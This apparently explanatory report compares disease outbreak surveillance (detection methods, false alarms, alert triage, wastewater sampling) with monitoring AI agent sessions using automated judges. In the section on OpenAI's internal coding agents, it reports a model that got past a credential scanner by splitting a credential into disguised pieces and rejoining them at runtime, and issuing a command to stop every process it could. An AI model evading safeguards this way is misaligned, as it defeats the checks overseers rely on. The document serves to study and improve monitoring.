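The best method, a regression with terms for weekday, month, holidays and long-term trend, detected 54% of the outbreaks. Two moving averages that give more weight to recent days detected 41% and 45%, and C1, C2 and C3 detected between 34% and 39%.

The background count strongly affected detection, which the averages don't show. The regression detected 85% of outbreaks in a series averaging two patients a day, but only 28% in one averaging 60. In a series averaging 35, it detected 35 extra patients on a single day 84% of the time, and 20 extra patients 46% of the time. When the 35 extra patients arrived over two days, detection fell to between 55% and 74%, depending on the outbreak's shape. Jackson and colleagues note that an alert doctor, or anyone looking at a graph, would probably notice the large, sudden surges that the methods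 detect well.

Some very long outbreaks appeared easier to detect than shorter ones only because they left more time for a false alert to occur. At one false alert per 100 days, a 32-day period has more than a one-in-four chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99³² ≈ 0.275).

Stoto, a statistician at RAND, simulated two outbreaks of 18 patients with flu-like symptoms at one hospital. In the fast outbreak, three patients arrived on the first day, six on the second and nine on the third. Outside flu season, the four methods had nearly a 100% chance of detecting it by the third day. During flu season, when thresholds have to be higher to avoid detecting flu itself, the chance on the third day was between 3% and 19%. In the slow outbreak, the 18 patients arrived over nine days. Outside flu season, the three methods that combine several days of data had about a 50% chance of detecting it by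 day nine. During flu season, no method reached 10%.

Other studies give higher and lower figures, partly because they allow different numbers of alarms. Hutwagner and colleagues reported sensitivities of 60% for C1, 71% for C2 and 82% for C3 in entirely simulated data, with roughly three to five false alarms per 100 outbreak-free days. In Seattle, where every method had the same alert rate, C3 did slightly worse than C2, so much of C3's apparent advantage in the simulated data may come from raising more alarms.

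New York's health department added 300 simulated outbreaks to citywide counts and got poor detection results, even though it allowed five false alarms per 100 days. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* reports an overall sensitivity of 19% for the best method and less than 2% for a CUSUM chart. These totals are puzzling because the same paper's breakdown by type of outbreak gives the best method a sensitivity of between 27% and 95%. The CUSUM chart did badly in both sets of figures, although in theory it has an advantage in detecting slow rises. In a separate test on neighbourhood clusters, the spatial scan detected 3% and the space-time permutation scan detected none.

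No method is best on every measure. Noufaily and colleagues compared several on simulated data made to resemble England's. The Farrington method gave the fewest false alarms, with a specificity of 98%. RAMMIE, a regression that English officials built for daily data, had a specificity of 95% but typically detected outbreaks two or three days earlier. The Farrington method was slower partly because the researchers had to run it on seven-day totals, which dilute a sudden rise. The ranking hardly changed from one type of illness to another, so an agency can choose based on whether it cares more about early detection or avoiding false alarms.

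### Different data streams detect different diseases

The choice of data can matter more than the formula. In *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems*, Colón-González, Lake and colleagues (2018) simulated a flu pandemic across England and the contamination of a local water supply with cryptosporidium, a parasite that causes diarrhoea. They estimated how many of the sick would appear in each of four data streams, then ran England's usual detection method on each stream. The table gives results for a medium-sized pandemic and for the largest water outbreak in a big city.

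| Data stream | Flu: median days to detection | Water outbreak: share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Family doctors, office hours | 61 | 84% |
| Family doctors, out of hours | 81 | 95% |
| Telephone helpline | 79 | 52% |
| Emergency departments | 87 | 0% |

All four streams detected every simulated pandemic. For the smallest water outbreaks in the same city, none had more than an 18% chance.

Emergency data would have missed the water outbreaks even if every emergency department in the country had reported, because the simulation assumed that only about 0.01% of people with this infection go to one, compared with 2.3% who see a family doctor. Colón-González and colleagues based those figures on earlier studies and expert judgement, so the exact detection rates are uncertain. Whatever the exact rates, more complete reporting helps only if sick people use the service being monitored. When they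 do, coverage matters a great deal. In one mostly rural area, out-of-hours data covered only 7% of the population, and full coverage would have raised detection of small water outbreaks from 5% to 93%.

### Why testers invent the outbreaks

Anthrax attacks are too rare to provide a long series of real cases for testing a detector. Natural outbreaks are more common, but health records rarely show exactly when one began, and they leave out any that everyone missed. If testers add an artificial outbreak to real data, they know its size and starting date and can repeat the test thousands of times. The real background data keeps the holidays, reporting errors and odd fluctuations that a wholly artificial series might lack. *Approaches to the evaluation of outbreak detection methods* (Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues, 2006) found ten evaluations of syndromic methods that used synthetic data, eight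 of which combined artificial outbreaks with real background counts.

A real outbreak may not follow any of the curves that testers choose for this approach. Mandl, Reis and Cassa, in *Measuring Outbreak-Detection Performance By Using Controlled Feature Set Simulations*, also point out that the approach treats the background counts as pure noise, although they probably contain real outbreaks. If a method detects one of those, the test records a false alarm.

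These simulations also assume that the case definition recognises every artificial patient, because testers add the patients directly to the daily count. New York's narrow flu-like category recognised only 15% of influenza patients. If a system with that recognition rate needs 20 extra recorded visits to raise an alarm, about 130 extra people with influenza would have to arrive. Sensitivity figures from these simulations therefore describe only the last stage of detection and overstate the sensitivity of the whole system. Watkins and colleagues recommend combining simulation with investigation of real alarms, which is slower but covers what the simulation leaves out.

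### When the baseline moves overnight

A company that counts the AI sessions its judges flag has a similar daily series. People use coding agents less at weekends, and the number of users tends to grow. Suppose a judge flags 100 sessions each weekday and 40 on each weekend day. The mean is 83 and the standard deviation 29, so C1's threshold is about 171, and weekday flags could rise by 70% without an alarm. A regression with terms for weekday and trend, like the one that did best in Seattle, would account for both.

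A method that assumes a slowly changing baseline would not deal with sudden changes that the AI company makes itself. A disease baseline usually drifts over weeks, but a company can change its AI baseline within minutes by releasing a new model or rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured the effect of new models at OpenAI by applying the same judges to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive models in the GPT-5 series. In 11 of 20 categories of bad behaviour, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.4 and the model before it. An earlier release, GPT-5.1, had introduced a new fault called "calculator hacking", in which the model used web search as a calculator.

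Changing the judge or its instructions can shift the count even when the models' behaviour stays the same. For example, switching to the more detailed instructions that Yang and colleagues gave their judge would, by their figures, immediately raise the total daily number of flags by about a quarter.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, offer more reassuring evidence. They ranked 15 models by how often a judge found something misaligned, then repeated the ranking with a different judge. Only five of the 105 pairs of models changed order. But every model's daily count can still jump when the ranking stays the same, for example if a new judge flags 25% more sessions for each model.

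A company can avoid this by keeping the judge and its instructions fixed, as Williams and colleagues did for their before-and-after comparison. When it has to replace the judge, it can run both versions on the same transcripts for a few weeks and measure the difference. It can also run the new judge on stored transcripts, as far as its privacy rules allow, and recalculate the old baseline. A health department can't easily recalculate its baseline this way, because last year's patients are no longer there to examine.

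### Baselines for each version, and rates

Giving each model version its own baseline prevents a release from looking like an outbreak, but it also hides any fault present from a version's first day, because that fault becomes part of the version's normal level. Faults introduced by a new model are likely to be of this kind, since its release brings them to all its users at once. Comparing versions is therefore more useful for finding these faults, while alarms within a version mainly find later changes, such as a faulty tool or a new way of using the product.

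A new version has no history, so methods that need five years of data can't be used on it. *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks* describes a Brazilian system with a similar problem. It uses C1 and C2 with baselines of eight or 12 weeks because COVID-19 had disrupted the longer records. For AI, the same methods could start about a week after a release, though they would still be weak at detecting slow rises, as already described.

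A company can also estimate the baseline before a release. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply, had the new model write another, and used the rate of bad behaviour in these replies as a forecast. The forecast was closer to the real rate than the previous model's rate was in eight of the 11 categories that changed substantially with GPT-5.4. It was closer in only three of the nine that changed little, so the old rate is still a good guess when a release changes little. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies against a real figure of 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real one. A monitor using the calculator hacking forecast as its baseline would have raised an alarm almost immediately after the release, and investigators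 could have spent days looking for a change in the model before finding the error in the forecast.

Separate baselines should supplement the overall one. In experiments with two hospitals, Mandl and colleagues found that a separate model for each hospital was better at detecting an outbreak confined to one of them, while a combined model was better when the outbreak affected both. They suggest running both kinds. An AI company could monitor each version, product and large customer separately, as well as the total.

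When use is growing, there is reason to watch the rate of flags instead of the count. If flags rise from 50 to 75 while sessions rise from one million to 1.5 million, the rate is still five per 100,000. But changes in the exposure, here the number of sessions, can also distort the rate. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) describes how officials in England adapted the Farrington method during the pandemic to give daily COVID-19 warnings for 316 local areas from a 42-day baseline. They adjusted the number of positive tests for the total number of tests. In March 2021, secondary school pupils began regular rapid testing. The number of tests jumped and then fell back, which pushed up the share that were positive, and more areas received a red rating. The officials concluded that the swings in testing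 were producing false changes in the rate, and they went back to using case counts alone. In the paper's example, this changed one area's rating from red to green.

A free trial could do the same to an AI monitor by bringing in a million short, harmless chats for a week. The rate of flagged sessions would fall during the trial and rise when it ended, even if nothing had changed among regular users. Watching both the count and the rate would therefore be safer, as would calculating separate rates for short chats and long agent tasks.

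### Planting known cases

AI companies can improve on public health's use of artificial outbreaks. Mandl and colleagues suggested adding invented patients before the classification stage, so that a test would cover the case definition as well as the statistics. This is easy with AI because the raw material is text. A company can write transcripts in which an agent claims to have run tests it never ran, mix them with real transcripts, and count how many of the invented ones the judge flags.

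Suppose a company plants 200 transcripts containing one kind of case and the judge flags 150. The judge's sensitivity for that kind of case is 75%, plus or minus six percentage points. If the normal count is 100 flags a day with a standard deviation of 10, an alarm threshold three standard deviations above normal is 130. Reaching it takes 30 extra flags, which at 75% sensitivity means 40 extra real cases a day. The company can then plant cases in different patterns, such as 40 on one day or a few more each day for two weeks, and record how long the alarm takes. It needs to label the planted transcripts so that it can remove them from the real statistics.

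Like invented outbreaks, these tests measure sensitivity only to the cases somebody thought to invent. An invented transcript may also be more obvious than a real one. Replaying a real fault is more convincing. Williams and colleagues later showed that an audit of GPT-5.1's simulated conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before release, although by then they knew about it. Testing for scheming is difficult for much the same reason as testing for anthrax, since there are few, if any, confirmed cases of scheming from real use to copy. A judge that flags every planted example could still miss a model that hides its aims in a way nobody has imagined.

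### Trends and single cases

Statistical alarms work only for behaviour that is common enough. If flags occur independently, the standard deviation of the daily count is about the square root of its mean. A doubling then reaches the three-standard-deviation threshold only if the normal count is at least nine a day, and even at nine it would raise an alarm only about half the time. A 10% increase reaches the threshold only if the normal count is at least 900 a day. Real flags will often not be independent, because one customer's automated script can repeat the same fault thousands of times, so the normal counts needed are higher in practice.

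At GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking, a judge would flag nine of about 26,000 replies, which is a manageable daily sample. For a behaviour that occurs three times in 100,000 replies, getting nine flags would take 300,000 replies. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example of such a behaviour. That is enough to discover the behaviour, but far too small a sample to follow its trend.

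The formulas fail for very rare behaviour. If the past seven days had no cases, the standard deviation is zero and C1 and C2 can't be calculated, so the software substitutes a minimum standard deviation. This easily missed setting determines whether a single case raises an alarm. The standard minimum for C2 is 0.2, which gives one case a score of 5, enough for an alarm. New York's analysts increased the minimum to 1, so an alarm there takes three cases.

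A company does better to make that decision openly, based on how much harm one case could do. Exaggerated claims of finished work, unnecessary web searches and invented facts are common and usually do limited harm, so a company can learn most of what it needs from their rates. If a judge flags an agent for disabling its own logs or copying data to an outside server, the company should investigate the first time it happens, whatever the baseline.

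## False alarms and the work that follows an alert

An alarm is only a reason for someone to check whether anything is wrong. When real events are rare, most alarms are false.

### Why most alerts are false

False alarms add up within a single health department, just as they did across the 3,000 counties described earlier. Suppose one department monitors 200 data streams, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm each day. (The numbers in this example and the next are illustrative.) The department would get an average of two false alarms a day, or about 730 a year. If the streams were independent, only about one day in seven would pass without one. To get only one false alarm a month, the department would have to raise its thresholds until each stream gave one about every 17 years, and thresholds that high would miss all but the largest outbreaks.

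The same problem arises when a monitor looks for single cases. Suppose it reads 10 million AI sessions, 100 of which contain the target behaviour. With a sensitivity of 90%, it flags 90 of those 100. With a specificity of 99.9%, it also flags one in a thousand harmless sessions, or about 10,000.

| | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 99.999% |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | about 10,000 | about 100 |
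| Positive predictive value | 0.9% | 47% |
| Review time at 10 minutes each | about 1,680 hours | about 32 hours |

The general formula is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of sessions that contain a real case, here one in 100,000. The false alarm rate has to fall to about that level before even half the alerts are real. Better sensitivity hardly helps, because even if a judge with 99.9% specificity caught all 100 cases, about 99% of its alerts would still be false.

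It is also hard to show that a judge is this specific. A company would have to run the judge on about 300,000 sessions known to be harmless, without a false flag, to be 95% confident that its specificity is at least 99.999%.

At the lower specificity, a reviewer would read about 111 harmless transcripts for every real case. Issues in Science and Technology warns that too many false events make responders less sensitive to real ones. This alert fatigue means that false alarms can cause staff to miss real cases, in addition to taking up their time.

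False alarms are not always the majority of alerts. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes a system that monitored hospital deaths in England across 135 hospital trusts and 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures. Each of the 16,470 combinations had a 0.1% chance per year of a false alarm, so chance alone could produce up to 49 alerts over three years. The system generated 255 in that time, so random variation could explain at most about a fifth of them. The rest were probably not due to chance, though they did not necessarily indicate failures of care. The share of false alarms was low because the threshold was strict and real differences in death rates were common enough to find.

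### From 67,505 alarms to 62 alerts

*Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019) reports that the software used by England's national syndromic service analysed more than 12,000 series each day and raised about 100 alarms. Just under 1% of the series therefore raised an alarm, which is close to the rate in the first example above.

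For the London 2012 Olympics, the service introduced a formal way of assessing alarms. Smith, Elliot and colleagues (2019) explain in *Syndromic surveillance: two decades experience of sustainable systems* that a long list of statistical alarms was not useful to the people leading the health response, who wanted an epidemiologist's interpretation.

An analyst first scores each alarm from 0 to 3 on four points: the size of the excess, whether the alarm is a repeat, whether other data systems show it too, and whether it runs against the national trend. An alarm with a high total normally goes to a consultant epidemiologist. The second stage is a check of whether the rise is odd for the season, clustered in one place, concentrated in one age group or unusually severe. The epidemiologist then decides whether to take no action, continue monitoring or alert public health colleagues. Lake and colleagues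 obtained the records for August 2013 to October 2015.

| Stage or outcome | Number | Share of alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms assessed | 67,505 | 100% |
| Second-stage scores recorded | about 570 | 0.8% |
| Decision to monitor | 380 | 0.6% |
| Decision to alert | 62 | 0.09% |

The service therefore sent out two or three alerts a month. It used the scores to guide these decisions, but some low-scoring alarms still became alerts. Alarms that led to an alert had averaged 6.8 out of 12 in the first stage, compared with 5.0 for those that led to nothing.

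Lake and colleagues tested whether software could make the same decisions. Their preferred classifier picked out 864 of the 67,505 alarms for monitoring or alert, including 365 of the 442 that epidemiologists had chosen, but it dismissed eight of the 62 alerts altogether. It also relied on information that people had already supplied, such as whether the analyst had called in a consultant, so it could not have replaced the first stage. Lake and colleagues recommend it as an aid to decisions and training, partly because a new threat might not resemble anything in the records.

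The records of the 62 alerts show what epidemiologists decided, not what was actually happening, so they do not give the service's true positive predictive value. Sensitivity is even harder to establish because, as Morbey, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating multi-purpose syndromic surveillance systems*, nobody has a complete list of the events such a service should have detected. A rise in coughs may come from flu, another virus or polluted air, so an alert that correctly detects one can count as a false alarm for another. Morbey and colleagues also note that each stage of review should raise the positive predictive value, but may add delay and miss real events.

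The service has since grown. By 2024 it drew on more than 200,000 patient encounters a day and assessed more than 50 statistical alarms each working day, according to *From Fax to Secure File Transfer Protocol*.

### Checking one signal against another

Health departments usually look for corroboration before they act. In *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*, Balter, Weiss and colleagues describe how staff checked whether one hospital accounted for most of the excess visits, phoned its emergency department to ask if anyone had noticed anything unusual, and looked at other data such as medicine sales. If they were still worried, they asked for that morning's patient log, which most hospitals had to photocopy, redact by hand and fax. For the most worrying signals, somebody read the medical charts.

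A diagnosis took much longer. In February 2004 the city recorded 1,803 visits for vomiting over two days, when it expected 1,487. The department sent 20 specimen kits to clinics and got samples back from ten children. Five samples went for viral testing, and four contained norovirus. The results arrived on March 24, more than five weeks after the signal. By then, outbreaks in schools and restaurants had suggested that norovirus was the cause.

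Requiring two sources to agree before raising an alarm sharply reduces false alarms if the sources go wrong for different reasons. Two independent streams, each with a 1% daily false alarm rate, would both give a false alarm on the same day only about once in 10,000 days. But the requirement also misses more outbreaks. If each stream had a 50% chance of detecting an outbreak, both would detect it only 25% of the time. The sources are also often not independent. During the 2001 anthrax attacks, syndromic systems around Washington raised alarms because frightened people filled the emergency rooms, although only five people in the area were known to have become ill from exposure. A second hospital's data would have seemed to confirm the first one's alarm because the same fear affected both.

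An AI company can corroborate flags in the same way by having a second judge review them. In the example of 10 million sessions, suppose the second judge catches 90% of the real cases it sees and clears 99% of the harmless sessions. The 10,090 flags would shrink to about 181, of which 81 would be real. Overall sensitivity would fall modestly, from 90% to 81%. These figures assume that the second judge doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Two judges built on the same model might both misread the same harmless joke or accept the same plausible excuse. Tool logs and database records, discussed earlier as confirmatory tests, don't have this weakness.

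### Ranking alerts instead of counting them

A value that barely passes an alert threshold triggers the same alert as one that passes it tenfold. Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, in *Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking*, faced this problem at Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group, which they describe as a national curator of public health data. When they rebuilt several existing alert systems, the systems produced tens of thousands of alerts. They cite a 2019 paper titled "What Can You Really Do with 35,000 Statistical Alerts a Week Anyways?" When a day's alerts were dull, reviewers couldn't tell whether the country was healthy or the thresholds were wrong, and they lost interest.

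Their replacement scores every data point by how far it departs from what reviewers would expect, then lists the most unexpected first. Reviewers work down the list and stop when the entries no longer seem worth reviewing. They can filter out sources that nobody maintains and group related points into one event, such as a rise in respiratory illness across several counties. The system has handled up to five million data points a day.

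Joshi and colleagues report a 54-fold gain in efficiency, measured as events recorded per minute, for the system's three reviewers over a three-month evaluation. The paper's summary compares the new system with "traditional alert-based methods", but the 54-fold gain is relative to manual searching on an exploratory dashboard, which the reviewers had gone back to after the alert systems failed. The gain over an earlier prototype that also ranked the data was fivefold, and that figure is a better guide to what the later improvements added.

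The events included faults in the data as well as possible outbreaks, so recording more of them per minute doesn't mean anyone caught outbreaks sooner. The comparison was also sequential, so the reviewers had time to get better at the job, but the gain is large enough that practice alone seems unlikely to explain it.

Ranking helps reviewers use limited time well, but it can hide events that the score undervalues. Joshi and colleagues believe that reviewers rarely misjudged the events they saw, and that many more events went unseen further down the list. Reviewers might also stop early after reading several dull entries at the top. An AI company that ranked flagged sessions by severity would have the same weakness, because a judge that mistook sabotage for a clumsy error would rank the session too low for anyone to review. The company could check for such mistakes with little effort by reading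 a few entries from the bottom of the list each day.

### Do syndromic systems detect outbreaks first?

The best-documented case against syndromic surveillance comes from New York. Between November 2001 and August 2004, the city's emergency-department system produced 236 signals for vomiting or diarrhoea. Ninety-eight were citywide, and three-quarters of those came during the usual seasonal waves of norovirus and rotavirus. The other 138 pointed to a particular hospital or neighbourhood, and investigators linked none of them to an outbreak. During the same period, the health department investigated 49 gastrointestinal outbreaks that it had learned of in other ways, none of which the system had detected.

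In 36 of the 49, few or no patients had gone to an emergency department, so no formula could have helped. In others, patients went to hospitals outside the system, arrived over several weeks, or came as a group under a label such as "school incident", which the software could not classify.

One outbreak at a school made 150 children ill, and 65 of them went to the same emergency department, where a doctor reported the outbreak that day. The hospital was outside the surveillance system, so Balter and colleagues later added its data to see what would have happened. The school's neighbourhood had six diarrhoea cases when the model predicted 0.2. But the excess ranked only 25th among the 138 local signals, and the researchers doubted that anyone would have investigated it. Analysing each age group and combination of symptoms separately would have given a stronger signal, but doing so every day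 would have produced 296 more signals a year.

Some of the 138 local signals may have reflected real outbreaks. Staff documented only 20 of the 236 investigations, and emergency doctors rarely order tests for an upset stomach. The 49 missed outbreaks are therefore stronger evidence against the system than the unexplained signals are.

*Issues in Science and Technology* describes a trial in which four research teams ran their methods on old data from five metropolitan areas. When the teams accepted a false alarm every two to six weeks, their best methods found all eight respiratory outbreaks and typically six of the seven gastrointestinal ones. But another team had already identified these outbreaks in the data, which probably favoured events large enough to see.

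*The effectiveness of syndromic surveillance for the early detection of waterborne outbreaks* (Hyllestad, Amato and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 18 studies and found no conclusive evidence that syndromic surveillance detects these outbreaks early. Sensitivity was below 50% in the studies of past outbreaks that reported it. *Early Detection and Monitoring of Gastrointestinal Infections Using Syndromic Surveillance* (Adedire, Love and colleagues, 2024) was more favourable. Of its 29 studies, 16 reported potential for earlier detection, four reported it with reservations, seven were unclear and two found none. However, several members of the review team help run the English service, and reporting potential is weaker than showing that detection was earlier. *Syndromic surveillance systems to detect outbreaks of gastroenteritis in high-income countries* (Mutawalli, Dyda and colleagues, 2026) examined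 ten studies of sources such as medicine sales and telephone advice lines. Eight were purely retrospective, so the signals they found came too late to protect anyone, and most did not report any public health response.

The benefit can still be large. In a 2022 correction to their review, Hyllestad and colleagues say monitoring calls to a health advice line could have detected one Swedish outbreak about two and a half months earlier and limited it to about 2,300 cases instead of 18,500.

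### The case for tracking and reassurance

People who run these systems now tend to defend them as tools for routine monitoring. Smith and colleagues, who include builders and users of the English service, accept that very few systems could detect a small number of early cases from a biological or chemical release. They value the service for tracking the size and spread of known problems, such as flu seasons and heatwaves, and for showing that a feared problem has not appeared. In Adedire and colleagues' review, 27 of the 29 studies described this kind of monitoring. It can still give useful warning, as when an English threshold based on the share of health-line calls about vomiting gave hospitals up to four weeks' notice of pressure from norovirus.

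Symptom data can also show how large a known outbreak is. *DiD IT?* cites a Swedish analysis in which telephone data suggested an outbreak was ten times larger than the official count. *Syndromic Surveillance for Local Outbreaks of Lower-Respiratory Infections*, a Dutch study, argues that the method may be most valuable for new or uncommon pathogens, which doctors and laboratories are more likely to miss.

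According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, a surveillance system can legitimately be used to reassure people only if it has been shown to find outbreaks of the expected sort. In 2005 an explosion at the Buncefield oil depot sent a plume of smoke over parts of south-east England, including London. Officials followed health-line calls and visits to family doctors for breathing problems, and told the incident team that they saw no effect on the public's health. This was reasonable because serious harm from the smoke would have affected many people, with symptoms that the system recorded. The same counts would be almost no evidence of whether ten people had inhaled anthrax.

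Both the practical defence and this condition should apply to AI monitoring. A judge with modest sensitivity can still show whether false reports of success are becoming more common, as long as it misses a steady share of them. But somebody would need to know how well it detects scheming before using it to show that a company's agents never scheme.

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI published figures from the system that reviews its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions. No real session triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were red-teaming, or deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. Members of two safety and security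 teams reviewed these alerts. The system also flagged every case that employees had separately reported, and found others that they had not reported.

A small team can handle about seven moderate alerts a day. Even if all 1,000 alerts were false, specificity at that severity level would still be 99.995%, assuming 20 million sessions. That is good by the standard of the earlier table.

The figures are much weaker evidence about sensitivity. Employees report the behaviour they notice, which is probably also the easiest for a monitor to catch. Suppose, for illustration, that the sessions contained 1,000 real cases, 100 obvious and 900 well hidden. Employees report 20 of the obvious cases, and the monitor catches all 100 obvious cases and 90 hidden ones. The monitor has then flagged every case that employees reported, but it has caught only 190 of the 1,000 real cases, a sensitivity of 19%.

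The number of reports also matters. At 95% confidence, a perfect record on ten reports is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 74%. With 50 reports, the lower limit would be 94%. Both figures apply only to the kind of case that employees notice.

The absence of top-level alerts has the same limitation. If the monitor had a 50% chance of catching each case of scheming, it would miss all of five real cases only about 3% of the time, so having no alerts would be fairly good evidence that there were few cases. If it had a 1% chance, it would miss all of 100 real cases more than a third of the time. Nobody can tell from the alert counts alone which situation applies. Finding out by reading unflagged sessions at random would take a lot of work, because if the monitor had missed ten cases in ten million sessions, a reviewer would have to read about a million to expect to find one.

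The red-team sessions could provide a better measure because, like planted transcripts, they contain known cases. OpenAI could count how many of these the monitor missed, although the count would cover only tricks the staff had thought of.

A later account, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), includes a test of this general kind but gives no alert counts. It describes an internal model that can work on one task for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. In one case, a scanner blocked the model after detecting an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never encountered it whole. Each step could look acceptable alone. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows a whole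 session.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on a machine, but it timed out. Somebody who graded the attempt instead of the outcome might have rated it more severe. A replay is still better evidence of sensitivity than agreement with employees' reports, because the testers start from a list of known cases. But this list was short and contained only incidents that somebody had already found, and the model didn't always repeat its behaviour.

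Unlike the March system, the new monitor can pause a session and ask the user to look, and the user can let the work continue if the alarm was false. This makes the first review quick, and the reviewer is someone who knows the task. However, the user also wants the task finished, and may start dismissing alerts without reading them if there are too many. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

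### Choosing a threshold by what a mistake costs

Whether a positive predictive value is too low depends on the resources that review takes and the loss it can prevent. Suppose reviewing an alert takes resources worth c, the alert has a probability p of being real, and catching a real case prevents a loss of L. Review is worthwhile when p × L is greater than c, which means p must be greater than c/L.

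Suppose reviewing an alert costs $50. If catching a case prevents a loss of $1,000, at least 5% of alerts must be real to justify the reviews. The share of real alerts is well below 5% for the judge with 99.9% specificity and well above it for the one with 99.999%. If catching a case prevents a loss of $1 million, one real case in 20,000 alerts is enough, and even the less specific judge far exceeds that rate. Public health officials accept the same reasoning for bioterrorism, where almost every alarm will be false.

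The rule applies to the extra alerts that a lower threshold adds, which are usually weaker than the existing ones. Suppose a company lowers its threshold so that sensitivity rises from 90% to 95% while false alerts rise from 10,000 to 50,000. Each real case then costs an average of about $26,000 to find, but the five extra cases require about 40,000 more reviews and cost roughly $400,000 each. That is worth paying to prevent a loss of $1 million but not a loss of $100,000. A company that looked only at the average cost could easily lower the threshold too far.

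Different kinds of misbehaviour should therefore have different thresholds, because disabling a log can lead to far greater losses than exaggerating a progress report. L counts only the loss that review can still prevent, so it is lower for a monitor that reads sessions only after they end. The burden of review includes more than wages, because people have to read customers' private conversations and a tired reviewer may miss the case that matters.

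Acting on an alert is much more disruptive than reading it, so it needs stronger evidence. New York recorded its first signals of diarrhoea on October 27, 2002, and wrote to the city's doctors on November 13, after more signals had appeared and laboratory tests had found a likely virus. Even then, it asked only for more testing and better hygiene. OpenAI could pause its long-running model after incidents like the split credential partly because few people were using it. Withdrawing a model from millions of customers would disrupt far more work, so a company would want to confirm the cause first, or take a smaller measure in the meantime, such as switching off the one tool involved.

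## Sampling a whole population: wastewater and AI traffic

Emergency-department data cover only people who seek care, just as a search of unhappy users' conversations covers only users who noticed a problem. Wastewater surveillance avoids this gap because infected people shed a virus into the sewer whether or not they feel ill. The closest counterpart in AI monitoring is a random sample of ordinary sessions with users' identities removed, because it doesn't depend on anyone complaining.

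### From an infected person to a reported level

In *Inferring Numbers of Wild Poliovirus Excretors Using Quantitative Environmental Surveillance* (2021), Perepliotchikov, Ziv-Baran and colleagues measured the main steps for polio in Israel. Infected people without symptoms shed an average of about two million infectious units of virus per gram of stool. At roughly 100 grams of stool a day, each person sheds about 200 million units daily.

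The virus then mixes with everything else in the sewer. At a treatment plant or manhole, an automatic sampler draws a little sewage every 30 minutes for 24 hours and pools it into a composite sample. A laboratory concentrates the sample, extracts the genetic material and usually runs a polymerase chain reaction (PCR) test, which copies one stretch of it until there is enough to detect. The fewer rounds of copying this takes, the more virus the sample contained. In the Israeli tests, a sample that needed 3.7 more rounds contained a tenth as much virus. The laboratory also added a known amount of another virus's genetic material to each sample. If the test found less than half of it, something in the sewage was probably blocking the reaction, and staff repeated the work.

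A simple division gives the expected concentration:

Concentration = (infected people × virus shed per person per day) / daily sewage flow

Suppose, for illustration, that each infected person sheds a billion copies of a virus's genetic material a day into a sewer system that carries 20 million litres daily. One infected person then adds 50 copies per litre. If the laboratory needs at least 1,000 copies per litre to detect the virus, about 20 people must be infected before a test is positive, or more if some of the virus decays on the way. At the shedding rate measured for polio, one person would add ten infectious units per litre to the same flow.

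In real sewers, dilution may not rise in strict proportion to population. Before the outbreak, Perepliotchikov and colleagues put vaccine virus into a Tel Aviv sewer and measured how much reached sites serving between 10,000 and 800,000 people. By their fitted formula, the virus would be only about 18 times as diluted at a site serving 80 times as many people, but the formula is based on just four sites.

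The sampling interval also matters. In their first attempts, the researchers poured the virus into the sewer quickly, sampled downstream every hour for two days and recovered nothing. They found it when they sampled every six to ten minutes. In one test, virus that entered the sewer quickly took about 18 minutes to pass a site downstream, so a sampler that draws every half hour could miss a single flush. The division above therefore works best when many infected people are using the sewer at different times.

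The researchers checked the whole calculation during a 2013 vaccination campaign, when children received a live vaccine and then shed it. They used national vaccination records and an earlier study of shedding to work out how many children should still be shedding the vaccine. The estimates from sewage followed the expected numbers but were too high, and the correction reduced a raw estimate of 1,000 infected people to about 385. A programme that has never made such a check should trust its trend more than its estimate of how many people are infected.

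Detection limits vary widely between viruses. *Direct wastewater extraction as a simple and effective method for SARS-CoV-2 surveillance* put the limit for COVID-19 at about five reported cases per 100,000 people. The National Academies' *Increasing the Utility of Wastewater-based Disease Surveillance for Public Health Action* (2024) cites a model in which more than one person in a thousand would have to be shedding Zika virus for a 50% chance of detection. A programme can therefore detect one virus very well and be nearly useless for detecting another in the same samples.

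### Rain, visitors and homes without sewers

Heavy rain can double the flow through a sewer and halve the concentration of virus, even if the number of infections hasn't changed. Laboratories correct for this by normalisation. One method multiplies the concentration by the flow, so 50 copies per litre in 20 million litres and 25 copies per litre in 40 million litres both come to a billion copies a day. Dividing this total by the population served makes towns comparable. Another method divides the concentration by that of pepper mild mottle virus, a plant virus that people excrete after eating peppers. The level of this virus follows the amount of human waste in the sample, so the method also helps correct for tourists or commuters changing the number of people using the sewer.

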